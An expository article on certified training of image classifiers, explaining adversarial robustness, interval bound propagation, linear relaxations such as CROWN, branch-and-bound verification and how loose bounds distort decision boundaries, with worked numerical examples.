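# Certified training of neural networks: how verified bounds shape decision boundaries and certified accuracy

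## What does it mean to certify a classifier and to train it for certification?

Certified training fits neural networks so that a separate program, the verifier, can later prove that small changes to an input don't change the network's prediction. It addresses a weakness that researchers documented in image classifiers in the early 2010s. Someone who knows a network's weights can usually make it misclassify an image by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) recounts that attackers broke many of the defence papers at one leading machine-learning conference before the review period ended. A proof rules out successful attacks that use the changes it covers, but certified training lowers accuracy. The provable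 bounds that are fast enough to compute during training are loose, and training on loose bounds tends to give simpler decision boundaries than robustness requires.

### Margins, boundaries and the ε-box

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ and $y$ for the correct class. The *logit margin* over a rival class $i$ is

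$$m_i(x) = f_y(x) - f_i(x),$$

and the prediction is right while every such margin is positive. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, so that a step across it changes the prediction.

Proving anything about "small changes" requires a definition of "small". The usual choice is a perturbation radius ε, the most by which any single coordinate of the input may move. The allowed inputs then form a box around the original image, called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Researchers scale pixel values from 0 to 255 down to 0 to 1, so ε = 2/255 means that each colour value may move by up to two steps out of 255. A mid-grey value of 128 may then become anything from 126 to 130, or from 120 to 136 at ε = 8/255. Neither change is easy to see, but every value in the image may move at once and in its own direction, and a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072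 values. The radius also has a natural upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that with ε above 0.5 an adversary can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could get right.

Certifying an image means proving that all margins stay positive throughout its box, so the decision boundary must not cut the box anywhere. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reduce this to the sign of a single number, the smallest margin over all rival classes and all allowed inputs. Mądry and colleagues illustrate why this is harder than ordinary accuracy. A straight line may separate two groups of points perfectly and still cut through the squares drawn around them, and a boundary that avoids the squares has to bend. In their experiments,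 small networks trained against strong attacks could not learn such a boundary and predicted one fixed class for every image. A constant classifier is perfectly robust because it has no decision boundary, but on ten equally common classes it is right only one time in ten.

Wong and Kolter also compute the largest ε at which they can certify a given image, which is a lower bound on the image's distance from the decision boundary. On handwritten digits, this value was about 0.007 for images that an ordinary network classified correctly, and about 0.1 after certified training at ε = 0.1. The ordinary network's true boundary may be farther from the images than their bounds could show.

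### The training problem and why nobody solves it exactly

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues gave the robust version the form that the field still uses, in which the adversary moves before the loss is computed:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \Big].$$

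Here $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the box and $L$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the *worst-case loss* of one example. The outer minimization is ordinary training, but on this worst-case loss.

The inner maximum is hard to compute. Most networks in this field use the ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function on the part of the box where those states hold, and a linear program can quickly find the smallest margin there. With $n$ ReLUs, however, there can be up to $2^n$ combinations of states. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may have to try every one.

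Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no clever method can avoid this in general, because the problem is NP-complete. Their proof builds logic out of ReLUs. For three inputs that are each 0 or 1, the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one input is 1 and equals 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU acts as an "or". Add up one such unit for each clause of a logical formula, and the question whether the sum can reach the number of clauses is the question whether the formula has a solution (the 3-SAT problem, a standard hard case in computer science). Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of this proof. The argument for membership in NP lacked a bound on the size of the numbers one would have to guess, and the device that was supposed to keep real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1 did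 not fully work. They repaired both, and the result came out stronger: the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, but this helps little in practice. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLUs each. A year later, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks with 8,300 to 230,000 hidden units. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers often do much better on particular images, but training would need the inner maximum for every example at every step.

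### A bound from below and a bound from above

One way round is to search for a bad input and accept whatever turns up. The standard search is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts at a random point in the box and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big),$$

so each step moves every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π pulls the result back into the box. For colour images Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on the scale of 0 to 255. The end point $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is a real allowed input, so the loss there cannot exceed the worst-case loss. Training on such points is *adversarial training*.

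PGD can fall short of the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated worse points might exist. Gowal and colleagues give an example using a handwritten eight with ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no perturbation that the network misclassified, but exhaustive search found one that it classified as a two. This doesn't refute the conjecture about gradient-based attacks, but it shows that PGD's failure to find an error doesn't guarantee that none exists. PGD's results also depend on the number of steps. The adversarially trained colour-image network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of test images correctly under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under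 twenty steps.

The other way round replaces the set of outputs that the network can reach from the box by a larger and simpler set that contains it. This is a *relaxation*; intervals and pairs of linear functions are the common kinds. If no output in the larger set puts a rival ahead, no allowed input does so either. A relaxation yields, for every rival $i$, a number $\underline{m}_i$ that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the box. Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the margins,

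$$L(f(x), y) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i(x)}\Big),$$

and every term grows as its margin shrinks. Putting the lower bounds in place of the margins can therefore only raise the loss, which gives the chain on which the whole subject rests:

$$L\big(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big) \;\le\; \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big).$$

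Wong and Kolter proved the right-hand inequality for any loss that rises with the rival logits and ignores a constant added to all logits. Gowal and colleagues construct the same quantity by setting the correct class's logit to its lower bound and every other logit to its upper bound, then applying the usual cross-entropy. There may not be any input that produces these logits. Some of the slack comes from the relaxation, but some would remain even with exact minima, because each rival class may have a different worst input and the formula combines them as if they were the same input. The expression is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce it, and where it becomes small enough, the network is provably robust on that training example. Training wholly or partly on bounds of this kind is called *certified training*.

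### What the three accuracies measure

*Standard accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a verifier proves that the prediction is correct throughout the box. Certified accuracy can never exceed empirical robust accuracy, because the attack must pick its input from the box and the proof covers every input in the box. The true robust accuracy, which usually can't be computed, lies between the two.

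Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack when both are measured on the same network, radius and images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists one network with 32.6% certified accuracy and 32.30% accuracy under attack. The certified figure is higher because it covers only the first 500 test images.

Wong and Kolter report all three measures at ε = 0.1 as error rates, which are converted to accuracies here. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small clothing images in the same format as the MNIST digits.

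| Data and training | Standard | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.93% | 18.32% | 0% |
| MNIST, certified | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 90.64% | 18.15% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, certified | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |

Together, the attack and the proof determine the certified digit network's true robust accuracy to within two percentage points, but for the ordinary digit network they show only that it lies between 0 and 18.32%. The table also shows that certified training lowered standard accuracy by less than one percentage point on the digits and by more than twelve on the clothing images.

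### Not robust, or not provably robust

An image without a certificate may have an adversarial example in its box, or it may be safe but the verification method cannot prove it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second case, a small network with two inputs and two classes. The correct class leads by at least 0.3 over the whole box, so the network is robust there. Interval bounds prove only that the margin is at least −0.6, which is too low to certify it. The true worst-case cross-entropy loss is about 0.55 and the interval bound on it is about 1.04, while a tie between the two classes gives a loss of 0.69. Training on the interval bound would keep changing this network, although its predictions in the box are already correct.

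A verifier that only computes such bounds is *incomplete*, because a positive bound proves that the smallest margin is positive but a negative bound is inconclusive. A *complete* verifier finds the sign of the smallest margin if it has enough time. The usual complete method, branch and bound, starts from an incomplete bound. If that bound is inconclusive, the method picks a ReLU and splits the problem in two, one part for each state of the unit. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the same step in the Reluplex solver. Each part is easier to bound tightly, and the splitting continues until the bounds settle every part or time runs out. Certified training needs bounds at every step, so it uses incomplete ones. Interval bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Complete verifiers then measure the certified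 accuracy of the finished network.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, then tried a relaxation. If both failed, they counted the image as attackable, which may overstate the number of vulnerable images. De Palma's limit, eight years later, is also ten minutes. Even with that much time, certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack. One of De Palma's adversarially trained networks kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the images it tried.

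In actual use, the correct label is unknown, so a certificate can show only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. It also does not cover changes outside the box, such as the simple rotations and specially made glasses that Wong and Kolter mention as attacks that have fooled image classifiers.

*Randomized smoothing* instead certifies an input by classifying many noisy copies of it and taking a vote, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. De Palma notes that it works best against changes limited in Euclidean length, which are a different threat from the ε-box.

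Most published comparisons of deterministic methods use the same few image datasets. MNIST consists of small grey images of handwritten digits, and the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3. Changes that large would be obvious in a photograph but leave a black-and-white digit readable. CIFAR-10 has colour images in ten classes, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, with a radius of 1/255. The network is nearly always CNN7, a plain seven-layer convolutional network that is tiny by the standards of current image models.

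## How are a network's worst-case outputs bounded?

Certified training needs a lower bound on every logit margin over the whole ε-box, at every training step. The methods that compute such bounds differ mainly in how much they keep about the inputs that neurons have in common. A network small enough to work by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad m=h_1+h_2-1.$$

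Here $m$ is the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, so the network predicts A where $m$ is positive and B where it is negative. The two examples are the point (1, 0) of class A and the point (0, 0) of class B, with ε = 0.4.

The network is robust at both points. Near (1, 0), $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and $x_2$ between −0.4 and 0.4, so both sums inside the ReLUs stay positive. The output is then $m = 2x_1 - 1$, whose smallest value is 0.2. Near (0, 0), $m$ has to stay negative. Because $m$ is convex in the inputs, its largest value over the box is at a corner, and the values at the four corners are −0.2, −0.2, −1 and −1. A perfect verifier would therefore certify both points, but the method that needs the least computation fails to certify either.

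### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one lower and one upper bound per neuron and passes them from layer to layer. For an affine layer $z = Wh + b$, it is convenient to write each input interval as a centre $c_j$ and a radius $r_j$, so that $h_j = c_j + r_j t_j$ with $t_j$ anywhere between −1 and 1. Then

$$z_i = (Wc+b)_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\, r_j\, t_j .$$

The sum is largest when every $t_j$ has the sign of $W_{ij}$ and smallest when every $t_j$ has the opposite sign. The new interval therefore has

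$$\text{centre } Wc+b, \qquad \text{radius } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. The same rule of applying the function to both ends works for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. As Gowal and colleagues point out, the centre-and-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, where a direct calculation with lower and upper bounds needs four. This explains IBP's cost of about two ordinary passes through the network.

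At (1, 0) the input has centre (1, 0) and radius (0.4, 0.4). The first layer maps this to centre (1, 1) and radius (0.8, 0.8), so both sums lie in [0.2, 1.8] and the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lower bound on $m$ is 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, so IBP fails to certify the point, although its true worst-case margin is +0.2. At (0, 0) both sums lie in [−0.8, 0.8], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 0.8]. The upper bound on $m$ is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = +0.6, although the true maximum is −0.2.

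Every interval in this calculation is exact until the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Near (1, 0), $x_1+x_2$ equals 0.2 only at the input (0.6, −0.4), and $x_1-x_2$ equals 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4), so no input gives both. But after the first layer, IBP keeps only a separate interval for each output and does not track that $x_2$ raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$ by the same amount, so it has to allow the pair (0.2, 0.2).

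Mao and colleagues put this loss into a formula for networks without activation functions, which also covers the example at (1, 0), because both ReLUs are active throughout that box. For two layers with weights $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$, the true output radius and the IBP radius are

$$\big|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}\big|\,\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|W^{(2)}\big|\,\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\varepsilon .$$

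To get the true radius, we multiply the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign cancel. IBP takes the absolute values of each matrix first, which prevents this cancellation. In the example, $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$ is (2, 0), which gives a true radius of 0.8, while the product of the absolute values is (2, 2), which gives an IBP radius of 1.6. The ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius, here 0.5, is the *tightness* of the IBP bound. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact.

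Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds at the last layer by subtracting the rows of its weight matrix before computing a single interval for the margin, the difference between two logits. Suppose that both logits contain the term $h_1$, with $h_1$ between 0.2 and 1.8. The term cancels in their difference, but separate intervals for the two logits would allow it to contribute anything from −1.6 to 1.6. Subtracting first takes little computation and removes the slack of the last layer, but not the slack added by earlier layers.

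### Linear relaxation and backward substitution

A tighter method keeps the inputs as variables in the formula and substitutes numbers only at the end. This works directly for affine layers, since a composition of affine functions is affine, but not for ReLUs, which are not affine.

Suppose that a ReLU's input $z$ is known to lie in $[l, u]$. If $l \ge 0$ the unit is always active and $h = z$. If $u \le 0$ it is always inactive and $h = 0$. Neither case needs any approximation, and these units are *stable*. An *unstable* unit has $l < 0 < u$, and the graph of its ReLU has a kink inside the interval. The smallest convex set that contains this piece of graph is a triangle:

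$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper side is the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The lower side consists of two lines, and a method that uses a single lower line must replace them with $h \ge \alpha z$, where the slope $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

With one line above and one line below every ReLU, a lower bound on the margin follows by substitution from the output backwards. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where an output has a positive weight, replace it by its lower line, and where it has a negative weight, by its upper line. The result is a weighted sum of ReLU inputs. Each of those is an affine function of the layer before, so insert that function, collect the terms and repeat. At the input layer this leaves

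$$m(x) \;\ge\; A x + d \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box},$$

and the smallest value of the right-hand side is $A x_0 + d - \varepsilon \sum_j |A_j|$, where $x_0$ is the original image. An upper bound follows in the same way with the roles of the lines exchanged. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, show that this one procedure underlies a whole family of verifiers, among them CROWN and DeepPoly.

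At (1, 0) both ReLUs are stable, so the substitution gives $m = (x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)-1 = 2x_1-1$. The input $x_2$ cancels, and the bound is the exact 0.2. At (0, 0) both units are unstable with $l=-0.8$ and $u=0.8$, and the upper line is $h \le \tfrac12 z + 0.4$. Adding the two lines gives

$$m \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+0.4+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+0.4-1 \;=\; x_1-0.2 \;\le\; 0.2 .$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel again, and the bound falls from IBP's 0.6 to 0.2. The true value is −0.2, but the point is still not certified because the bound is positive.

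The slope α of the lower line also affects the bound. The smallest value of $m$ around (0, 0) is −1. The method finds exactly this value with α = 0, but it finds −1.4 with α = 1/2, the slope of the upper line, and −1.8 with α = 1. Older members of the family, such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly set it separately for each neuron to keep the area between the lines small. That area is $u(u-l)/2$ with slope 0 and $|l|(u-l)/2$ with slope 1, so they use slope 1 when $u$ exceeds $|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise. This rule depends only on the bounds of the individual neuron, not on the final margin. In the example, $u$ equals $|l|$, so both slopes leave the same area, but slope 0 gives a bound of −1 and slope 1 gives −1.8.

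This precision takes more computation because the method needs the numbers $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It computes them by the same backward substitution, starting from that neuron instead of from the output. The bounds for layer 5 require a pass back through layers 4 to 1, those for layer 6 require another pass through layers 5 to 1, and so on. Salman and colleagues conclude that the time grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas the time for IBP grows in proportion to depth.

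### The dual bound of Wong and Kolter

Wong and Kolter derived the same calculation from optimisation theory. If every ReLU is replaced by its triangle, finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program in which any permitted choice of variables gives a valid bound on the original's optimum, though a poor choice gives a loose one. Wong and Kolter therefore don't need to solve either program. They set the dual variables with a formula applied from the network's output back to its input, multiplying by the transposed weights at each affine layer and by a slope at each ReLU.

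That backward run is the substitution described above in another notation. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual formula returns the same bound as substitution when both use the upper line of the triangle and a lower line of slope α. Setting α equal to the upper slope gives Fast-Lin, and choosing it for each neuron gives CROWN. Under mild conditions, the dual and the triangle program have the same optimum, so the best choice of dual variables gives the triangle program's bound and no choice gives a tighter one.

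### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

Most of CROWN's computation goes into finding the intervals of the hidden neurons, and CROWN-IBP takes those intervals from IBP instead. Kaulen and colleagues describe a forward IBP pass that supplies $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, followed by a single backward substitution that bounds the final margins. On the worked network, CROWN-IBP gives the same bounds as CROWN, 0.2 at both points, because the interval formula is exact for the first affine layer and the network has only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the IBP intervals widen from layer to layer, which makes more units unstable and their triangles larger, so CROWN-IBP is generally looser than CROWN.

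The backward pass needs one row of coefficients for each rival class, which means nine rows for ten classes and 199 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. *Loss fusion* reduces this to one row for any number of classes. It treats the training loss as one more layer of the network and bounds that single number directly, without first bounding every margin.

### The limit of the triangle

Choosing different lines would not lower the bound of +0.2 at (0, 0). At the input $x_1 = 0.4$, $x_2 = 0$, both sums equal 0.4. The triangle allows each ReLU output to be as high as 0.6 there, so $m$ can reach 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Any method that describes each ReLU only by its triangle has to allow this combination, however long it runs.

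Salman and colleagues call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*. They prove that it holds for the triangle program, for its dual, and even for the dual of the original problem with the exact ReLUs. It applies to IBP, CROWN, DeepPoly and the Wong–Kolter bound. The proof does not establish whether the barrier is far from the true worst case in networks of realistic size, since most of the fast methods' imprecision might come from falling short of the barrier. To find out, they solved the triangle program to its optimum, with separate linear programs for the bounds of every hidden neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

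The results below are for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. Salman and colleagues report error rates, which are converted to accuracies here. The exact solver ran for up to an hour per image.

| Training | ε | Under PGD | Exact solver | Optimal triangle bound | Wong–Kolter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
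| Certified (Wong–Kolter) | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

On the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, the optimum certifies about ten percentage points more than the fast bound but 17 and 27 points less than the exact solver. The true gap may be larger, because the exact solver ran out of time on many of these images. On the network trained with the Wong–Kolter bound, all the methods nearly agree. The pattern is similar for how far a digit can be perturbed before its prediction changes. PGD found errors at 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance on networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and at less than 1.5 times on networks with certified training, though these figures rest on only ten images.

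The barrier is therefore a serious obstacle to verifying a network trained without regard to bounds. It matters much less for a network whose weights have adapted to the bound, as Salman and colleagues acknowledge, citing IBP training as the example. The next section explains how the weights adapt and how this changes the decision boundary.

### Tighter relaxations

The triangle relaxation uses only the interval of the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs, but other relaxations can use more information about those inputs. In the box around (0, 0), $x_1$ is at most 0.4, so $x_1+x_2 \le x_2+0.4$. Since $x_2+0.4$ is also never negative, $h_1 \le x_2+0.4$. By the same argument, $h_2 \le 0.4-x_2$. Adding the two bounds gives $h_1+h_2 \le 0.8$ and $m \le -0.2$, which is the exact answer. This relaxation still treats one neuron at a time, but it bounds the neuron's output by the separate inputs rather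 than by their sum.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) confirms that the barrier does not apply to every single-neuron relaxation. It introduces a single-neuron relaxation significantly stronger than the triangle and builds two verification algorithms on it. One of them, a fast propagation method, outperformed the strongest possible method confined to the triangle in the experiments.

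*Multi-neuron relaxations* bound several ReLU outputs jointly. For the worked network, a suitable joint constraint is

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; x_1 + 0.4 .$$

The left side is convex, the right side is linear, and the two agree at all four corners of the box around (0, 0), so the inequality holds everywhere inside. Adding the two triangle lines gave only $h_1+h_2 \le x_1+0.8$. With the joint constraint, $m$ is at most $x_1 - 0.6$, so it is at most −0.2. Choosing which neurons to combine is difficult because a layer with 1,000 unstable units has almost half a million pairs, and most of them would tighten the final bound little or not at all.

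*Semidefinite relaxations* account for all pairs of variables at once. The equation $h = \max(0, z)$ holds exactly when $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h^2 = hz$. Because the last condition is quadratic, the relaxation replaces every product of two variables with an entry of a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as the matrix of actual products always is. Optimising over such matrices is a convex problem.

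The worked network shows how products help. Write $s = h_1+h_2$ and $d = h_1-h_2$. Adding the two equations $h^2 = hz$ and doubling the result gives

$$s^2+d^2 \;=\; 2x_1 s + 2x_2 d \;\le\; 0.8\,\big(|s|+|d|\big)$$

in the box around (0, 0). Completing the squares turns this into $(|s|-0.4)^2+(|d|-0.4)^2 \le 0.32$, so $s$ is at most $0.4+\sqrt{0.32} \approx 0.966$ and $m$ at most about −0.034. Each step uses only squares and products that the semidefinite relaxation retains, so the relaxation certifies the point too, with a bound at least this good.

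Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one in some cases, for example when a layer has a single neuron, and that the semidefinite method of the time handled only ReLUs. The semidefinite method would also need a matrix of 100 million entries to handle one image on a network with 10,000 hidden units.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, introduced in the first section, needs no better relaxation, because each split makes an unstable ReLU stable. At (0, 0), where the linear bound is +0.2, split on $h_1$ first:

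- If $x_1+x_2 \le 0$, then $h_1=0$. With the upper line for $h_2$, $m \le \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+0.4-1 \le -0.2$, which settles this case.
- If $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$, then $h_1=x_1+x_2$. With the same line for $h_2$, $m \le 1.5x_1+0.5x_2-0.6$, which reaches +0.2 at (0.4, 0.4). This case stays open, so split on $h_2$ as well.
  - If $x_1-x_2 \ge 0$, then $m = 2x_1-1 \le -0.2$.
  - If $x_1-x_2 \le 0$, then $m = x_1+x_2-1 \le -0.2$.

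All three finished cases have a negative bound, so the network provably predicts class B in the whole box. There are four combinations of states, but the method needed only three cases because the bound settled one branch early. Such savings make branch and bound practical, since a tight bound near the top of the tree removes a large share of the $2^k$ combinations for $k$ unstable units. Stable units never need a split, and at (1, 0) there is nothing to split. The number of unstable units depends on the weights, which helps explain why, in earlier work that Salman and colleagues report, an exact solver was fast on networks trained with the Wong–Kolter bound and much slower on ordinary ones.

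The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this search with the linear bounds described above. It won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for such programs, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound instead of fixing them by a rule. The β accounts for the conditions that splits create. After a split, only inputs with, say, $z \ge 0$ matter, but backward substitution takes its minimum over the entire box. The program therefore bounds $m - \beta z$ with some $\beta \ge 0$. Where $z \ge 0$, this quantity can't exceed $m$, so its minimum over the box is a valid lower bound on $m$ for the inputs that matter. Gradient ascent can adjust β as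 well.

α,β-CROWN also adds *cutting planes*, extra linear inequalities that exclude combinations of neuron values which no input can produce. The joint constraint on $h_1$ and $h_2$ above is an inequality of this type. Much of the calculation runs on graphics processors, and for small networks the program can hand the problem to a general mixed-integer solver.

One entrant in the competition, SuperSimple, never splits a ReLU, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN directly shows what branching contributes. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample with PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. On 60 problems from six image classifiers trained for certification, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 27. Each found 11 counterexamples. This set exaggerates the difference because its proposer chose the problems by how long α,β-CROWN had needed for them, and 36 of the 60 had taken more than 100 seconds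 or remained unsolved. On another set, with fully connected networks and short time limits, SuperSimple proved 21 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 25.

As of 2026, exact verification still leaves some problems on the same six classifiers unresolved. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, about 5%. The share ranged from 1.3% for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 to 14.3% for one at ε = 2/255.

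All of these proofs concern exact real numbers, but computers round. Salman and colleagues mention that DeepPoly and DeepZ account for rounding in their calculations. The competition's organisers tightened their check of counterexamples for 2026 because an earlier tolerance could count both a verifier's proof and a rival's counterexample as correct. In the main track they recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 14 from SuperSimple and 94 from another leading program. Certified accuracy therefore also depends on the verifier being free of errors.

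### Cost and precision

For a fully connected network with $L$ layers of $n$ units and $K$ classes, IBP needs about $2Ln^2$ multiplications per image, because it multiplies two matrices by vectors in every layer. CROWN-IBP adds a backward pass with a row for every rival class, which takes about $(K-1)Ln^2$ more. CROWN carries a row for every hidden neuron back through all earlier layers, so its total is of the order of $L^2n^3$. With seven layers of 100 units and ten classes, IBP needs roughly 140,000 multiplications, CROWN-IBP 770,000 and CROWN tens of millions.

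| Method | Work per image | Lower bound at (1, 0), must be positive | Upper bound at (0, 0), must be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | two forward passes | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP and one backward pass | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | a backward pass for every layer | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Optimal triangle bound | linear programs for every neuron | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Joint constraint on both ReLUs | a larger linear program | 0.2 | −0.2 |
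| Branch and bound | up to $2^k$ linear bounds | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The methods in the lower half of the table are too slow for training. At ten seconds an image, one pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take almost six days, and training needs many passes. That leaves IBP, CROWN-IBP and, for smaller networks, the full linear bounds. Networks trained with IBP usually perform best, even though its bounds are not the tightest of the three.

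## How does training on bounds distort the decision boundary?

Robustness alone already restricts the decision boundary, which has to stay more than ε away from every example. Training on bounds adds a further restriction, because a loose bound understates the margin and the network has to make up the difference. Let $m^\ast$ be the true smallest margin in an example's box and $s \ge 0$ the error of the bound, so that

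$$\underline{m} = m^\ast - s .$$

The example is robust if $m^\ast > 0$, but the bound certifies it only if $m^\ast > s$. Scaling up the output weights does not help, because it multiplies $m^\ast$ and $s$ by the same factor. Training can instead move the boundary farther from the example than robustness requires, or change the weights to make $s$ small. Moving the boundary takes up space that other examples may need, and keeping $s$ small limits the shapes the boundary can take.

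### Needed and excess distance

The network from the previous section, $m = h_1 + h_2 - 1$, is small enough that we can compute both restrictions. We add two more examples of class A, at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and keep ε = 0.4. The network predicts class B inside a wedge that opens to the left. The wedge's boundary is vertical at $x_1 = 0.5$, from $x_2 = -0.5$ to $x_2 = 0.5$. A diagonal extends left from each end of this segment, one passing between (0, 0) and (0, 2) and the other between (0, 0) and (0, −2).

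In the box around (0, 2) only the first ReLU is active, so $m = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is at least 0.2. By symmetry, the same bound holds around (0, −2). All four examples are therefore robust, and the boundary lies 0.5 from each, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. IBP certifies the two new points because only one ReLU is active around each, so no terms cancel. It still fails to certify (1, 0) and (0, 0).

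The obvious repair is to shift the boundary. Replace the −1 in the formula by $-c$, which puts the vertical part of the boundary at $x_1 = c/2$:

| Condition at all four points | Values of $c$ | Vertical part at |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | between 0 and 2 | $x_1$ between 0 and 1 |
| Robust at ε = 0.4 | between 0.8 and 1.2 | $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| IBP proves robustness at ε = 0.4 | below 0.4 and above 1.6 | nowhere |

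Requiring robustness limits $c$ to a fifth of the range that correct predictions allow, and no value of $c$ lets IBP certify every point. IBP certifies (1, 0) only if $c$ is below 0.4. The boundary is then more than 0.8 from that point, twice the distance that robustness requires, and it cuts the box around (0, 0). IBP certifies (0, 0) only if $c$ is above 1.6, and the boundary then cuts the boxes around all three class-A points.

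The factor of two comes from the tightness τ, which is 0.5 at (1, 0). As long as no ReLU switches, the true worst-case margin falls linearly as the radius grows, and the IBP bound falls $1/\tau$ times as fast. IBP therefore certifies a point only if the boundary is more than $\varepsilon/\tau$ away, although the point is robust if the boundary is more than ε away. The points (1, 0) and (0, 0) are 1 apart, so no boundary between them can be 0.8 from both. Even with the boundary shifted, IBP can certify both points only at radii below 0.25, while the network is robust at every radius below 0.5.

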